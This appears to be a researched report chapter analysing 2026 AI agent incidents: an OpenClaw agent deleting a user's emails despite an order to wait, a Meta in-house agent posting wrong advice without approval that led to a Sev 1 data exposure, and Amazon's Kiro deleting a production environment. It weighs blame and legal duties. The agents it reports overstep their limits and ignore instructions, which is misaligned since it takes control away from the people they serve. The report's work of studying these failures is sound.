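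The best remedy for Yue's request was to give the agent email access without the right to delete. Google lets account owners give a program permission to read their Gmail messages but not change them. Gmail's servers then reject any attempt to archive, trash or delete a message through that permission, even if the agent has lost its instructions and nobody is watching. The agent could still have read the inbox and suggested deletions, but Yue would have had to delete the emails herself afterwards or grant wider access for that stage.

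The restriction only works if the agent has no other way into the account. OpenClaw can control a web browser, so if the owner is logged in to Gmail on the same computer, the agent could still delete messages there.

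## March 2026: an in-house agent's advice leads to a data exposure at Meta

Public knowledge of the March incident comes from press reports, most of which go back to one article. On 18 March, Jyoti Mann of The Information described the incident from internal messages and an incident report the outlet had seen, and Meta confirmed it. By the next day, The Verge had a longer statement from Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson. Down (2026) reported similar comments from the company in the Guardian article *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*. Nearly all other accounts retell these articles, so they do not independently confirm them.

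The Information reported that the incident happened the previous week, roughly 9 to 15 March, but the exact day is not public. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the monitor that also covered Yue's emails, is dated 18 March, the day the news came out.

### From a forum question to a data exposure

The incident unfolded in six steps:

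1. A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum, according to the documents that The Information saw. TechCrunch, a technology news site, calls this "a standard action".
2. A software engineer had the in-house agent analyse the question. This also comes from The Information's documents.
3. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information cites the internal messages for this. The Verge, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, adds that the answer was meant only for the engineer.
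4. The employee who had asked the question acted on the answer, which was wrong, according to TechCrunch's retelling of The Information's article.
5. This started what Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* calls a "domino effect", and engineers gained access to company and user data that they had no authorisation to see.
6. The exposure ended after nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta rated the incident Sev 1.

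The accounts differ on who followed the advice and how long the exposure lasted. The Decoder reports that "a second employee" followed it, and Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, writes "another employee". Either phrase could mean a third person who happened to read the thread. But TechCrunch, Engadget and Down all identify the person as the one who had asked the question, which fits Meta's statement to The Verge mentioning the employee's own reply on the thread. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at "over two hours" and credits The Information. Other outlets that relied on the same article give two hours or slightly less, so ITPro's figure is probably a mistake.

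### The unapproved post

"Without approval" could mean that a rule or software check required Meta's tool to get the engineer's consent before posting, and that this safeguard failed. It could also mean that the tool was always free to post and the engineer didn't expect it to. Engadget's wording, that the engineer "did not direct it to do so", suggests the second. None of the accounts mentions an instruction to wait or a broken approval step. Meta would need to repair the safeguard in the first case and add one in the second.

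Clayton described the tool to The Verge as "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". Such an environment is normally a closed-off workspace for writing and testing code that limits the files and systems an agent can reach. This one evidently still let the agent post advice on a forum that other employees read. The environment offered no protection when someone followed that advice, because that person was working outside it with their own access.

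The post was labeled as AI-generated. According to the statement Landymore quotes from The Verge, a footer disclaimer and the employee's own reply showed that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot. Clayton added that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Meta told the Guardian that a person could also have given bad advice.

It is unclear whether the employee knew that nobody had approved the answer. On a forum where colleagues use agents to help each other, a reader could reasonably assume that the engineer had read an AI-written answer and chosen to share it. The wording of the disclaimer might settle this, but Meta has not released it.

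### The two hours of exposure

No public account describes the change the employee made, but a hypothetical example shows how one could have had such a large effect. Suppose an employee asks why a reporting program can't read a data table. The agent recommends adding a user group to the table's access list, and the employee, who manages the table, does so. If the group includes every engineer in a large department, all of them can now open the table. If other tables copy their access settings from this one, the engineers can open those too. All of this can happen without a break-in, because the employee was authorized to edit the list.

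The people who gained access to the data were Meta engineers. Down's headline calls the incident a "leak to employees", and several outlets call it a breach, but no account reports that the data left the company.

Meta's main reassurance was that "no user data was mishandled". This doesn't rule out the possibility that unauthorised employees could see user data, and The Information reported that they could. It also doesn't cover company data, which was exposed too. Meta didn't define "mishandled", so the term might not include an engineer coming across a user's records during ordinary work and closing them again.

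Engadget also reported, citing an unnamed source, that there was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access or made the data public. The Decoder attributes this to Meta's spokesperson, but the statements from Meta that other outlets quote don't include it, so Engadget's attribution is probably right. Investigators could check the two hours fairly thoroughly if Meta's systems log every time someone opens a file, but without such logs they could miss misuse. Engadget thought the lack of harm might owe more to "dumb luck than anything else", which is possible, though two hours is also not long for people to discover access that they don't know they have.

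### What a Sev 1 rating means

Meta's engineers call incidents SEVs and number them by severity, with lower numbers for worse ones. The scale covers ordinary breakdowns as well as security issues, although TechCrunch describes it as a measure of the latter. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a study of Facebook's data centres, lists three levels. Losing a particular Facebook feature was a SEV2, and losing an entire product or a whole data centre was a SEV1. Of the 2017 incidents involving switches in Facebook's server racks, about 85% were SEV3, 10% were SEV2 and 5% were SEV1.

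SEV1 was the highest level in that study, but The Decoder, TechCrunch and others describe the March incident's rating as the second-highest. Meta has presumably added a level above it, so the study's examples may overstate what a Sev 1 involves today. Those examples are also all outages, and Meta doesn't seem to have published its criteria for rating exposed data, so readers can't infer from "Sev 1" how many files or users were involved.

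Some Sev 1 incidents do little lasting damage. Digital Watch's *Global tech outage hits Meta's content moderators* describes a worldwide outage that disrupted tools used by Meta's outside content moderation firms. The outage led to a SEV1 alert, but Meta resolved it the same day and reported minimal effects on moderation.

Under the rules described in the 2019 study, an incident's rating reflected its worst point, and engineers never lowered it as they brought the problem under control. If Meta still works this way, the March rating reflects how serious the exposure was at its peak. Meta could then rate the incident Sev 1 and maintain that nobody had misused the data without contradicting itself.

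Hamy, who worked at Instagram for three and a half years and handled more than 50 SEVs, describes Meta's incident process in *How Meta runs blameless Post-mortems at scale* (2024). Engineers open an entry in a SEV tool, deal with the problem, and write a report in the same tool covering the root cause, impact and timeline. The most serious incidents go to a review meeting, where specialists and the owners of affected systems question the person in charge of the SEV. Meta holds a company-wide meeting for the worst incidents and smaller ones for areas such as privacy.

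The reviewers go through the timeline in stages:

- start, when the problem began
- detection, when someone or something noticed it
- escalation, when it reached the right team
- mitigation, when the team stopped the immediate harm
- remediation, when the team fixed the problem for everyone affected
- close, when the follow-up work was complete

The published figure of nearly two hours probably covers the time from the start of the exposure to its mitigation, but the reports don't include a breakdown of that time. Meta needed better alarms if the exposure went unnoticed for, say, 100 minutes and an engineer then closed it in ten, but not if an alarm went off at once and the rest of the time was spent finding the team that could reverse the change.

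Meta told the Guardian that the internal alert showed how seriously it takes data protection, which is partly plausible. *Meta's SEV culture*, an @Scale talk about the company's practice, promotes the idea that more SEVs make its services more reliable, and describes how Meta encourages this attitude from an engineer's first day. A company with this attitude will record more incidents than one that keeps quiet. This explains why Meta declared an incident, but not why it chose the second-highest level.

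### Errors in later coverage

The first sentence of The Information's article may have caused some of the confusion. It describes a rogue agent "taking action without approval that led to the exposure" of data. The action was the forum post, but someone who read only that sentence could easily think the agent had exposed the data directly.

The agent analysed a technical question and posted advice. None of the accounts based on Meta's documents or statements mentions user data in the post, but Harvey (2026), in *This Week in AI*, a column on the business technology site eWeek, wrote that the agent "posted unauthorized analysis of company and user data".

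*Meta Grapples With Rogue AI After Massive Internal Data Leak*, a Techstrong.ai article, says the agent "bypassed human oversight" and its advice led to a "misconfiguration". The first phrase is a dramatic but defensible description of posting without approval, but it is not evidence that the agent got past Meta's access controls. In the reported sequence, an employee made the change, and nothing suggests that the agent touched the data. Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, made this point to ITPro, saying the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach". "Misconfiguration" is a plausible guess at what the employee did, but neither Meta nor The Information's documents, as reported, describe the change.

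A comment in Down's article could mislead in a similar way. Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of a consulting company, compared the agent to a junior intern and said that nobody would give an intern access to "all of your critical severity one HR data". Meta has not confirmed that the incident involved HR records or an agent with access to them, and "severity one" was the rating of the incident, not a class of data.

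Retellings have also added detail about the exposed data. The Information described it as "sensitive company and user data". Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) describes data about "employees and users", and FAUN.dev's *A Meta AI Agent Posted Without Permission. Then Things Got Worse* describes "proprietary code and user data". The first-hand reporting does not specify whether the company data included staff records, source code or business strategies.

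BestHub's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Two‑Hour Security Crisis* has the most errors. It names the agent as OpenClaw and reports that the incident affected hundreds of thousands of users and opened systems to thousands of engineers. It cites The Information and TechCrunch, but neither number appears in TechCrunch's article or in the other outlets' summaries of The Information's article. The OECD's entry, whose text is AI-generated, also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw". Meta did not own OpenClaw, but it had bought Moltbook, the social network for OpenClaw agents, a week before TechCrunch's article, and this may have contributed to the mistake.

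### What Meta has not disclosed

The incident report that The Information saw should answer many of the remaining questions, if it follows the format that Hamy describes. Meta has not published it. The following are still unknown:

- The technical question, the agent's answer and the change that the employee made.
- The kind and amount of data. TechCrunch has "massive amounts" and the Guardian "a large amount", but neither gives a figure.
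- The number of engineers who gained access, and whether any of them opened the data.
- The number of users whose data was exposed.
- The name of the agent tool, the model behind it and the instructions it had been given.
- The way in which Meta discovered the exposure, and what it changed afterwards.

Nobody outside Meta can explain why the advice was wrong without seeing the question and the answer. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, gave Down a general explanation: an engineer who has spent two years at a company knows which systems affect customers and what tends to break, while an agent lacks this knowledge unless someone puts it in the prompt, and even then it can fade. That is a sensible explanation of how an agent could give advice that was technically correct but dangerous at Meta. But the agent could just as well have made a factual error about a command or a setting. Landymore's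 article mentions only "inaccurate information", which fits a factual error slightly better.

The most important gap is what the "additional issues" were. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report indicated that unspecified additional issues led to the breach. Privacy Guides reports more weakly that an employee told The Information that other security issues contributed to the incident's severity, which may mean only that they made the result worse. In either case, the wrong advice does not fully explain the incident. One of the issues may have been an access system that let a single employee's change spread so far without a second person's review, but this is speculation.

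Meta sometimes publishes its own account of a failure, as it did in 2021 after an outage took down all its services for seven hours. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter for software engineers, pointed this out in June 2026, when Meta had not published one for a wave of Instagram account takeovers. It appears not to have published one for the March exposure either.

Later disclosures have not supplied the missing information. On 5 August, Meta announced that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems during a security test. Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Zuckerberg a long list of questions, including whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorised access to the internet or to external systems (Blunt Rochester, 2026). Her letter does not mention the March incident. Meta could answer that question fully without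 mentioning it either, because the March exposure involved internal systems and the agent is not known to have broken into any of them.

*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation published on 26 August, draws on internal documents Reuters obtained. *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta had risen by 40%. The March exposure may well be among them, but the company-wide figure doesn't show what the employee changed or who could see the data.

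## Whether the agent or the engineers caused the exposure

Meta blamed the employee who followed the agent's advice, while outside specialists mostly blamed the agent or the way Meta had deployed it. The facts partly support both views, because the agent wrote the wrong answer and the employee acted on it.

### Meta's defence

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton made most of the company's case in a statement to The Verge, which Landymore quotes at length. Clayton said the agent had only answered a question, and the employee knew from the disclaimer that the answer was automated. According to Clayton, the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". A spokesperson also told Down that a human could have given bad advice.

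Landymore read this as "shifting the blame to human error", which is fair. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) instead emphasised the agent's role, reporting that employees had unauthorised access "thanks to an AI agent" and its inaccurate advice.

Clayton was right about who made the change. As far as anyone has reported, the agent never touched the exposed data or the controls on it. But the claim that it "took no action" beyond answering plays down the post. An agent posts on a forum by calling a tool, just as Yue's agent trashed emails by calling one, and this post gave the advice to someone who could act on it. Clayton doesn't address the missing approval in the published quotes, though The Information reported it from Meta's internal communications.

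The disclaimer is a weaker defense for Meta than it might seem. It presumably warned the employee that the answer could be wrong, but a general warning doesn't show which part is wrong or how to test it. People ask technical questions because they don't know the answer, so it is odd to fault the asker for not having "known better". It is more reasonable to expect the employee to have made other checks. Depending on the change, the employee might have tried it on test data, looked up who would gain access, or asked the system's owner. Nobody outside Meta knows whether such checks were available, or whether the employee made some that missed the problem.

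The comparison with a human adviser is accurate, but it weakens the rest of the defence. Engineers gave each other wrong advice long before AI agents existed. If Meta considers this normal, it should expect employees to follow some of that advice, and the systems that hold user data should withstand it. The comparison therefore shifts some of the blame from the agent to Meta's access controls, not to the employee.

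### The critics' arguments

A human expert might have tested the advice before posting it, and would at least have had to decide to post it under their own name. In March, no person made that decision. This is the clearest difference between the agent and the careless colleague in Meta's comparison, although a hurried colleague might have pasted in the agent's answer without reading it.

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who spoke to Down, blamed the agent's lack of the background knowledge that an experienced engineer has. He said this knowledge fades even when someone puts it in the prompt. Down gives the example of a person heating a room, who doesn't need to be told not to set the sofa on fire.

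This is conjecture as an account of the March incident. Down writes only that it "may explain" what happened, and nothing suggests that O'Reilly had seen the question or the answer. Fading is the least likely part, because a forum question and its answer would normally take up little of a context window, whereas Yue's agent had a huge inbox to read. More plausibly, Meta's agent never had the relevant fact, such as the number of engineers in a certain user group.

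O'Reilly's argument also doesn't explain why the employee then made the change, since someone working at Meta presumably had some of the accumulated sense that O'Reilly described. The employee may have been new, or working outside their usual area.

Tarek Nseir, the consultant, criticised Meta's management, telling Down that Meta and Amazon were in "experimental phases" with agents and were not "taking an appropriate risk assessment". He thought the weakness must have been "very, very obvious" to Meta afterwards, and perhaps even at the time. The causes of most accidents look obvious afterwards, so hindsight is weak evidence that Meta could have foreseen this one. The disclaimer on the agent's post is better evidence, because someone at Meta had evidently considered that readers might trust the agent's answers too much and had chosen a label as the safeguard. Nseir's complaint then amounts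 to saying that a label was not enough for a tool whose readers could change access to user data.

Security software companies also drew lessons from the incident, but some of their remedies fit it poorly. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) quotes Gidi Cohen, chief executive of Bonfy.AI, who said that neither the engineer nor the agent had a lasting notion of "who actually should see this data". That describes the failure well. Cohen's remedy includes software that inspects an agent's output before it reaches email, chat or an internal portal. But no first-hand account mentions user data in the agent's post, so a scanner looking for such data would probably have found nothing.

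Cynthia Lee of Delinea, which sells access management software, recommended giving each agent only the access it needs. This would have helped in March if Meta had restricted the agent's permission to post on the forum. Restricting the agent's access to data would have made no difference, because the employee made the change with their own access.

Nik Kairinos of RAIDS AI, another vendor, came closer when he told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output" and that most organisations were planning for a different threat. A survey in the same article partly supports him. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found in August 2025 that 78% of security leaders named access and permissions for "non-human identities" as their main security concern. That concern is sensible, but an agent with no access to user data could have written the March post.

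### Removing one link at a time

One way to test a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The table applies it to four steps in the reported sequence.

| Link removed | Likely result | Did the link require an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The unapproved post | Uncertain, because the engineer might have caught the error or passed it on | Yes, because a person who posts advice has decided to post it |
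| The error in the advice | No exposure from this change | No, because a person could have made the same error |
| The decision to follow the advice | No exposure | No, because an employee made it |
| An access system that let one change open so much data | A much smaller exposure, or none | No, because a wrong change by anyone could have had the same effect |

The unapproved post is the only step that required an agent, but the effect of removing it is the least certain. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer might well have shared it anyway, since they were looking into a colleague's question. The error can't have been obvious to everyone, because the employee who asked the question missed it. Whether the engineer would have caught it depends on how well they knew the system and how carefully they read the answer.

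An approval step could still prevent many such incidents, even if it wouldn't have prevented this one. Suppose agents at a company write 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain a dangerous error. If the engineers who run the agents catch 60% of those errors in review, 20 dangerous answers are posted to the forum. If readers catch half of them, people act on 10. Without the review, all 50 are posted and people act on 25.

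The result is worse if readers assume that a colleague has already reviewed the answer. If they catch only 20% of the errors, they act on 40 of the 50 dangerous answers. An unapproved post can therefore skip human review and also make readers less careful. A label reading "no person has reviewed this answer" would help more than one reading "AI-generated".

These rates are invented. In their published remarks, neither Meta nor its critics gave figures for how often engineers check an agent's advice, although Meta's defence depends on how often they do. If most engineers at Meta test such advice before using it, the employee was unusually careless. If few do, Meta had built a tool that relied on a check its staff didn't normally make.

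Meta's point that a human could have made the same error similarly leaves out how often errors occur, which also affects the risk. An agent that is right as often as a good engineer but answers 20 times as many questions will give 20 times as many wrong answers. If the agent is instead more accurate than the average colleague, replacing human advice with the agent's would reduce errors. Meta has published nothing that would show whether its in-house agent increases or reduces errors.

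The best remedy would be in the access system. Requiring a second person to approve any change that opens user data to a large group would have given Meta another chance to catch the mistake. This rule would work equally well against wrong advice from a colleague, a typo or a malicious employee. It is hard to say more without knowing what the change was or what the "additional issues" in Meta's internal report were.

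The agent's error and the employee's decision both caused the exposure, and the but-for test does not rank them. Control is a better guide to responsibility. Meta built the agent, enabled it to post, employed both engineers and ran the access system. Choosing between the agent and the engineer matters for deciding what to repair, but in either case Meta is responsible to the users whose data was exposed.

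The *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also puts the duty to comply with data protection law on "any organisation developing or deploying AI agents". The statement concerns a consumer product, not Meta's in-house tool. A company would be unlikely to meet that duty by arguing that an employee should have double-checked.

### Whether exposure to employees is a data breach

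According to Knowles, Meta says the data did not leave the company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines a breach as any breach of security that leads, even by accident, to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". This is broader than the everyday sense of the word, which suggests an intruder.

A decision against Meta shows that this can include access by a company's own staff. The Data Protection Commission (2024), the Irish regulator that leads on Meta for the EU, examined how Meta had stored passwords from Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the Facebook app. Meta normally scrambles passwords so that nobody can read them, but in January 2019 it discovered that it had accidentally recorded those of tens of millions of EU users as plain text on internal systems. Meta decided that this wasn't a personal data breach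 and did not inform the regulator until 21 March.

The Commission disagreed, finding a breach of security because the storage violated Meta's own policy and normal industry practice. It also found that unauthorised disclosure does not require an outside attacker, and that making the passwords available to Meta employees was enough. The fines totalled €91 million: €8 million for failing to report the breach in time, €8 million for failing to document it, and €75 million for inadequate security.

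The March exposure probably meets the same definition. The Information reported that employees without authorisation could access user data, and such access would almost by definition break Meta's own rules. The data must also relate to identifiable people, as "user data" normally does. European law would apply if some of those people were in the EU, which is unconfirmed but likely given Meta's user base.

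Under the GDPR, a company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The deadline still applies if the exposure has ended. If Meta recognised the March incident as a personal data breach in the week it occurred, the 72 hours would have run out by about 18 March, the day The Information published its story.

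Meta would have a better argument against notification than it had in 2019. The March exposure lasted about two hours, whereas the passwords had been accumulating since code changes in November and December 2018. Passwords are also unusually risky to expose, because anyone who obtains them can take over accounts. If access logs showed that no unauthorised employee had opened any user data in March, Meta could reasonably have concluded that the risk was low.

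In the password case, Meta told the Commission that its investigation had found no abuse by anyone inside or outside the company. The Commission still concluded that, for the larger of the two password discoveries, Meta could not reasonably have dismissed the risk during the notification period. So the report that nobody took advantage of the March exposure would matter only if Meta had established this quickly and had good logs to support it.

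Meta must keep a record of a personal data breach even if it doesn't have to report it. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedy, so that the regulator can check whether Meta's decision was justified. The internal incident report that The Information saw might serve as this record. It isn't publicly known whether Meta notified the Irish regulator.

The EU may relax these rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for higher-risk incidents. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states' governments had agreed their position on the reform. The change came too late for the March incident, but under the higher threshold Meta might not have to report a similar exposure in future.

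### Meta's privacy order in the United States

Meta must also follow a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC issued its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) after the government alleged that the company, then called Facebook, had violated a 2012 order. The 2020 order contains a reporting rule and a separate rule on employee access, and the access rule fits the March incident much better.

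Under the reporting rule, Meta has 30 days to report a "Covered Incident", a confirmed case in which a third party obtained, or probably obtained, the information of at least 500 users in violation of Meta's platform terms. An internal exposure probably doesn't count. The definition of a third party is broad and doesn't explicitly exclude employees, but the platform terms govern outside parties such as app developers, and the order deals with employees elsewhere. Data that was merely open to view might not count either, because a Covered Incident requires actual or likely access, collection, use or sharing.

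The FTC order requires Meta to design and maintain controls that let "only those employees with a business need" access tables in its data warehouses that are known to contain user information. If the data exposed in March was in such tables, those controls failed for about two hours. That wouldn't automatically violate the order, since even a well-designed control can fail occasionally. The FTC would need to know whether the failure was a one-off or a sign of badly designed controls.

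The order is also relevant to Nseir's complaint about risk assessment. It requires Meta to assess internal risks to user information at least once a year, including those from employee training and software development. Meta must also review privacy before introducing any new or modified practice that involves collecting, using or sharing user information. A tool that only answers technical questions might not need a review, but it would be hard to exempt one that can read user data. If Meta did review the in-house agent, the documents should show whether anyone considered the danger of wrong advice.

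Another part of the order forbids Meta from misrepresenting how well it protects user information. This gives the company a legal reason to word its public statements carefully, and may help explain the narrow claim that "no user data was mishandled".

Employee access to user data was already disputed before March. In a lawsuit reported by CyberScoop, Attaullah Baig, a former security employee at Meta, alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data, including information covered by the FTC order. Baig says Meta fired him in April 2025 in retaliation, while the company cited poor performance. His allegation concerns a different part of Meta, but if it is true, the business-need rule was failing there on a much larger scale than in the two-hour accident in March.

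### Regulators since March

No regulator is known to have opened an inquiry into the March exposure. Ireland's closest recent action is the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December. The Commission had raised "critical data protection concerns" with several technology companies, mainly about agents that read private messages and about training AI models on those messages. The statement doesn't name the companies or mention the March incident.

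The FTC has been trying to reopen its 2020 case against Meta over alleged privacy violations. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026) reports that the government asked a federal court in April to deny Meta's request to block the proceedings. The dispute was in court before the exposure and is not evidence that the FTC is investigating the exposure.

An independent assessor reviews Meta's privacy programme every two years under the order, and is the outsider most likely to have learned the details. Meta must disclose all material facts to the assessor, who must look for gaps in the programme and cannot rely primarily on management's assurances. The assessor could therefore ask for the access logs and the text of the agent's post.

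## What the two episodes share and where they differ

The similarity between the two episodes has more to do with how people set up agents than with Meta. It is also narrower than most of the coverage suggested. When the March exposure became public, several outlets presented it as Meta's second agent failure in a month.

### How the press joined the two cases

In its article on the exposure, TechCrunch wrote that "rogue AI agents have already posed a problem at Meta" and gave Yue's deleted emails as the example. The Decoder introduced the same example with "This isn't an isolated case", and The Verge mentioned it too. Futurism's *Panic Stations* described Yue's mistake as "perhaps presaging" the March incident. Smaller sites went further. The blog Virtual Uncle called the cases "part of a pattern", and ComplexDiscovery, a site for specialists in security and legal data, described "Meta's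 consecutive AI agent incidents" as a turning point.

There is some basis for linking the two episodes, since Yue works on alignment at Meta, both agents acted without approval, and the March tool resembled OpenClaw. But Meta was much less involved in Yue's case. Meta built the March agent, its engineers used it, and the exposed data was in Meta's care. Yue's agent was connected to Meta only through her job. It ran on her own Mac mini and deleted personal email, and no report suggests that Meta supplied or approved the software. If she had worked at a bank, the deletion would probably have been reported as a story about OpenClaw rather than about banking.

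ComplexDiscovery concluded from both cases that a company's identity and access controls may fail to catch agents "operating inside enterprise environments". This fits the March exposure well, but not Yue's February deletion. Her mailbox was private and Meta's controls had no bearing on it, so tighter company access rules would not prevent a repeat.

The OECD's automated record of the March incident conflates the two agents by referring to "Meta's OpenClaw". The AI-generated text also mentions other agents attacking company systems and stealing data, so its source was probably a round-up of several cases, and a summary of such an article could easily match an agent to the wrong company. The OECD's record of the February incident lists businesses among those affected and gives the business function as "ICT management and information security", although the emails were personal. Anyone using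 these records to count agent failures in corporate IT would probably include the deletion of Yue's emails.

Down's Guardian article makes a different connection. It groups the March exposure with outages at Amazon and with OpenClaw agents that mass-deleted emails, as products of the same technology, and doesn't mention Yue by name. That grouping is easier to defend than a pattern at one company, but it is very broad. Engadget added a security flaw that exposed user information on Moltbook, the social network Meta had just bought. The flaw was an oversight in a site built with AI-written code, and Engadget doesn't describe any agent going beyond its task there.

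### The two cases side by side

| | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Software | OpenClaw, which is public and open-source | An in-house tool that Meta built |
| Where it ran | Yue's Mac mini | A development environment at Meta |
| Task | Suggest which emails to archive or delete | Analyse a colleague's technical question |
| Limit crossed | An explicit order to wait | The engineer had not approved the post |
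| Who performed the harmful act | The agent | The employee who followed the advice |
| How someone noticed | Yue saw the agent's commands in her chat | Not disclosed |
| How it ended | Yue quit the programs on the Mac mini | The access ended after nearly two hours; Meta has not explained how |
| What was harmed | Yue's personal mailbox | The confidentiality of company and user data |
| Whether it could be undone | Probably, if the emails were in the trash or archive | Access could end, but anything already seen stayed seen |
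| Evidence | Yue's posts and screenshots, plus public code | Press accounts of internal documents, partly confirmed by Meta |

Yue chose the agent, ran it herself, accepted the risk and lost her own emails. In the March incident, Meta made the tool, an engineer ran it, a colleague acted on its advice, and the users whose data became accessible had no say. This is a good reason to treat March as the more serious case, even if it turns out that nobody opened the records.

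The harm in February is better established, though Yue could probably reverse it. The March exposure could have caused anything from no harm to a serious loss of privacy, and if an engineer read a record, Meta couldn't undo that.

Stopping the agent worked in February because the agent was doing the damage. In March, the agent's part ended when it posted. Once the employee had made the change, shutting down the agent or even deleting its post would have left the data exposed until someone reversed that change. The stop phrases that OpenClaw's developers added after Yue's experience would not have helped.

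The two incidents also differ in what the evidence supports. There is better evidence that the March exposure happened, because a reporter saw internal documents and Meta confirmed the event even though it was embarrassing, while the February deletion depends on one person's account. The evidence about causes is much stronger for the February deletion, because outsiders can study OpenClaw's code and stage a similar clean-up, which nobody outside Meta can do with the in-house tool involved in March.

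### From analysis to action

The main similarity is that both agents took action when their tasks called only for text. Yue's agent trashed and archived emails, and the agent in the Meta incident published an answer where a colleague would read it.

Yue's task did not require the agent to delete email, and the task at Meta did not require the agent to post. Without permission to do these things, neither agent could have taken its unwanted action, no matter what information the model had lost or misinterpreted.

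An agent can easily move from analysis to action because searching a mailbox and deleting from it are both tool calls, and by default its software doesn't mark the change from one to the other. A person asked to list old emails would probably notice if they started deleting them instead.

Both tasks also had an obvious next step. People usually sort old emails to get rid of some, and work out the answer to a forum question to post it. Developers train agents to finish jobs, which may make a model more likely to continue past the point where the user wanted it to stop. Applying this explanation to these two episodes is a guess, since neither Yue nor Meta has identified the model involved.

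### Where the likeness ends

Both agents acted without permission, but only Yue's is reported to have disobeyed an order. TechCrunch wrote that Yue had told her agent to confirm with her before acting, and that the March agent had posted its answer without asking the engineer for permission to share it. No account of the March incident mentions an instruction to ask first.

The February agent failed to follow an instruction, while the March agent may only have failed to infer that it shouldn't post its answer. A colleague asked to look at a forum question might well reply on the thread, and few people would call that insubordinate. If Meta's internal report shows that the engineer told the agent to keep its answer private, or that the tool had a rule against posting unasked, the two cases are much more alike than they now appear.

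Compaction, the explanation for the February deletion, doesn't carry over to the March exposure either. None of the reports on March mentions it, and handling a single forum question gives little reason to suspect it. Two agents can both exceed their tasks for unrelated reasons.

The most important difference is whether a person made a decision between the model's output and the damage. In February, the computer ran a command the model wrote, whereas in March an employee read the model's advice and chose to follow it.

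The two episodes complicate the usual lesson that a person should approve what an agent does, because how much approval helps depends on whether that person can tell a good action from a bad one. Yue knew which emails she wanted and would have refused a plan to trash everything older than 15 February as soon as she saw it. The employee in March was in a much worse position to judge. A person did, in effect, approve the harmful change in March, and the data was exposed anyway. People are more likely to be able to judge a plan to delete their own emails than technical advice on an unfamiliar system.

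### Amazon's outages

Amazon, another large company with its own AI agent, had similar trouble. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people told the newspaper that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in a region in mainland China.

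Amazon published a sharp reply on 20 February, two days before Yue's first post. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted the company about it.

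Most of Amazon's post is compatible with the Financial Times report. It doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, and it doesn't mention the plan to delete the environment. GeekWire noted that the newspaper's original article had already included the "user error, not AI error" defence. The two accounts differ mainly over blame and scale. Amazon calls the interruption "brief", although it lasted 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also objects to the word "outage" when only certain services are unavailable.

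The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose such a drastic solution, so "user error" is at best part of the cause. Meta's defence in March, that a person could have made the same mistake, similarly didn't explain why the agent made it.

Kiro had approval steps. An AWS spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said that by default Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, but that the agent had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and called the outages "small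 but entirely foreseeable".

These statements are hard to reconcile exactly. The engineers may have switched off the request for authorisation, or the operator's role may have allowed changes without sign-off. Either way, the software had an approval step that didn't prevent the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This suggests that peer review was not previously compulsory for everyone with such access.

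In the Amazon case, Kiro did the damage itself, as Yue's agent did in February, and a company's own tool caused trouble in the company's own systems, as in March. But the engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, so it didn't move from analysis to action as the other two agents did. All three agents had more power than their jobs required: Yue's had a delete command, Meta's could post, and Amazon's had an overly broad role.

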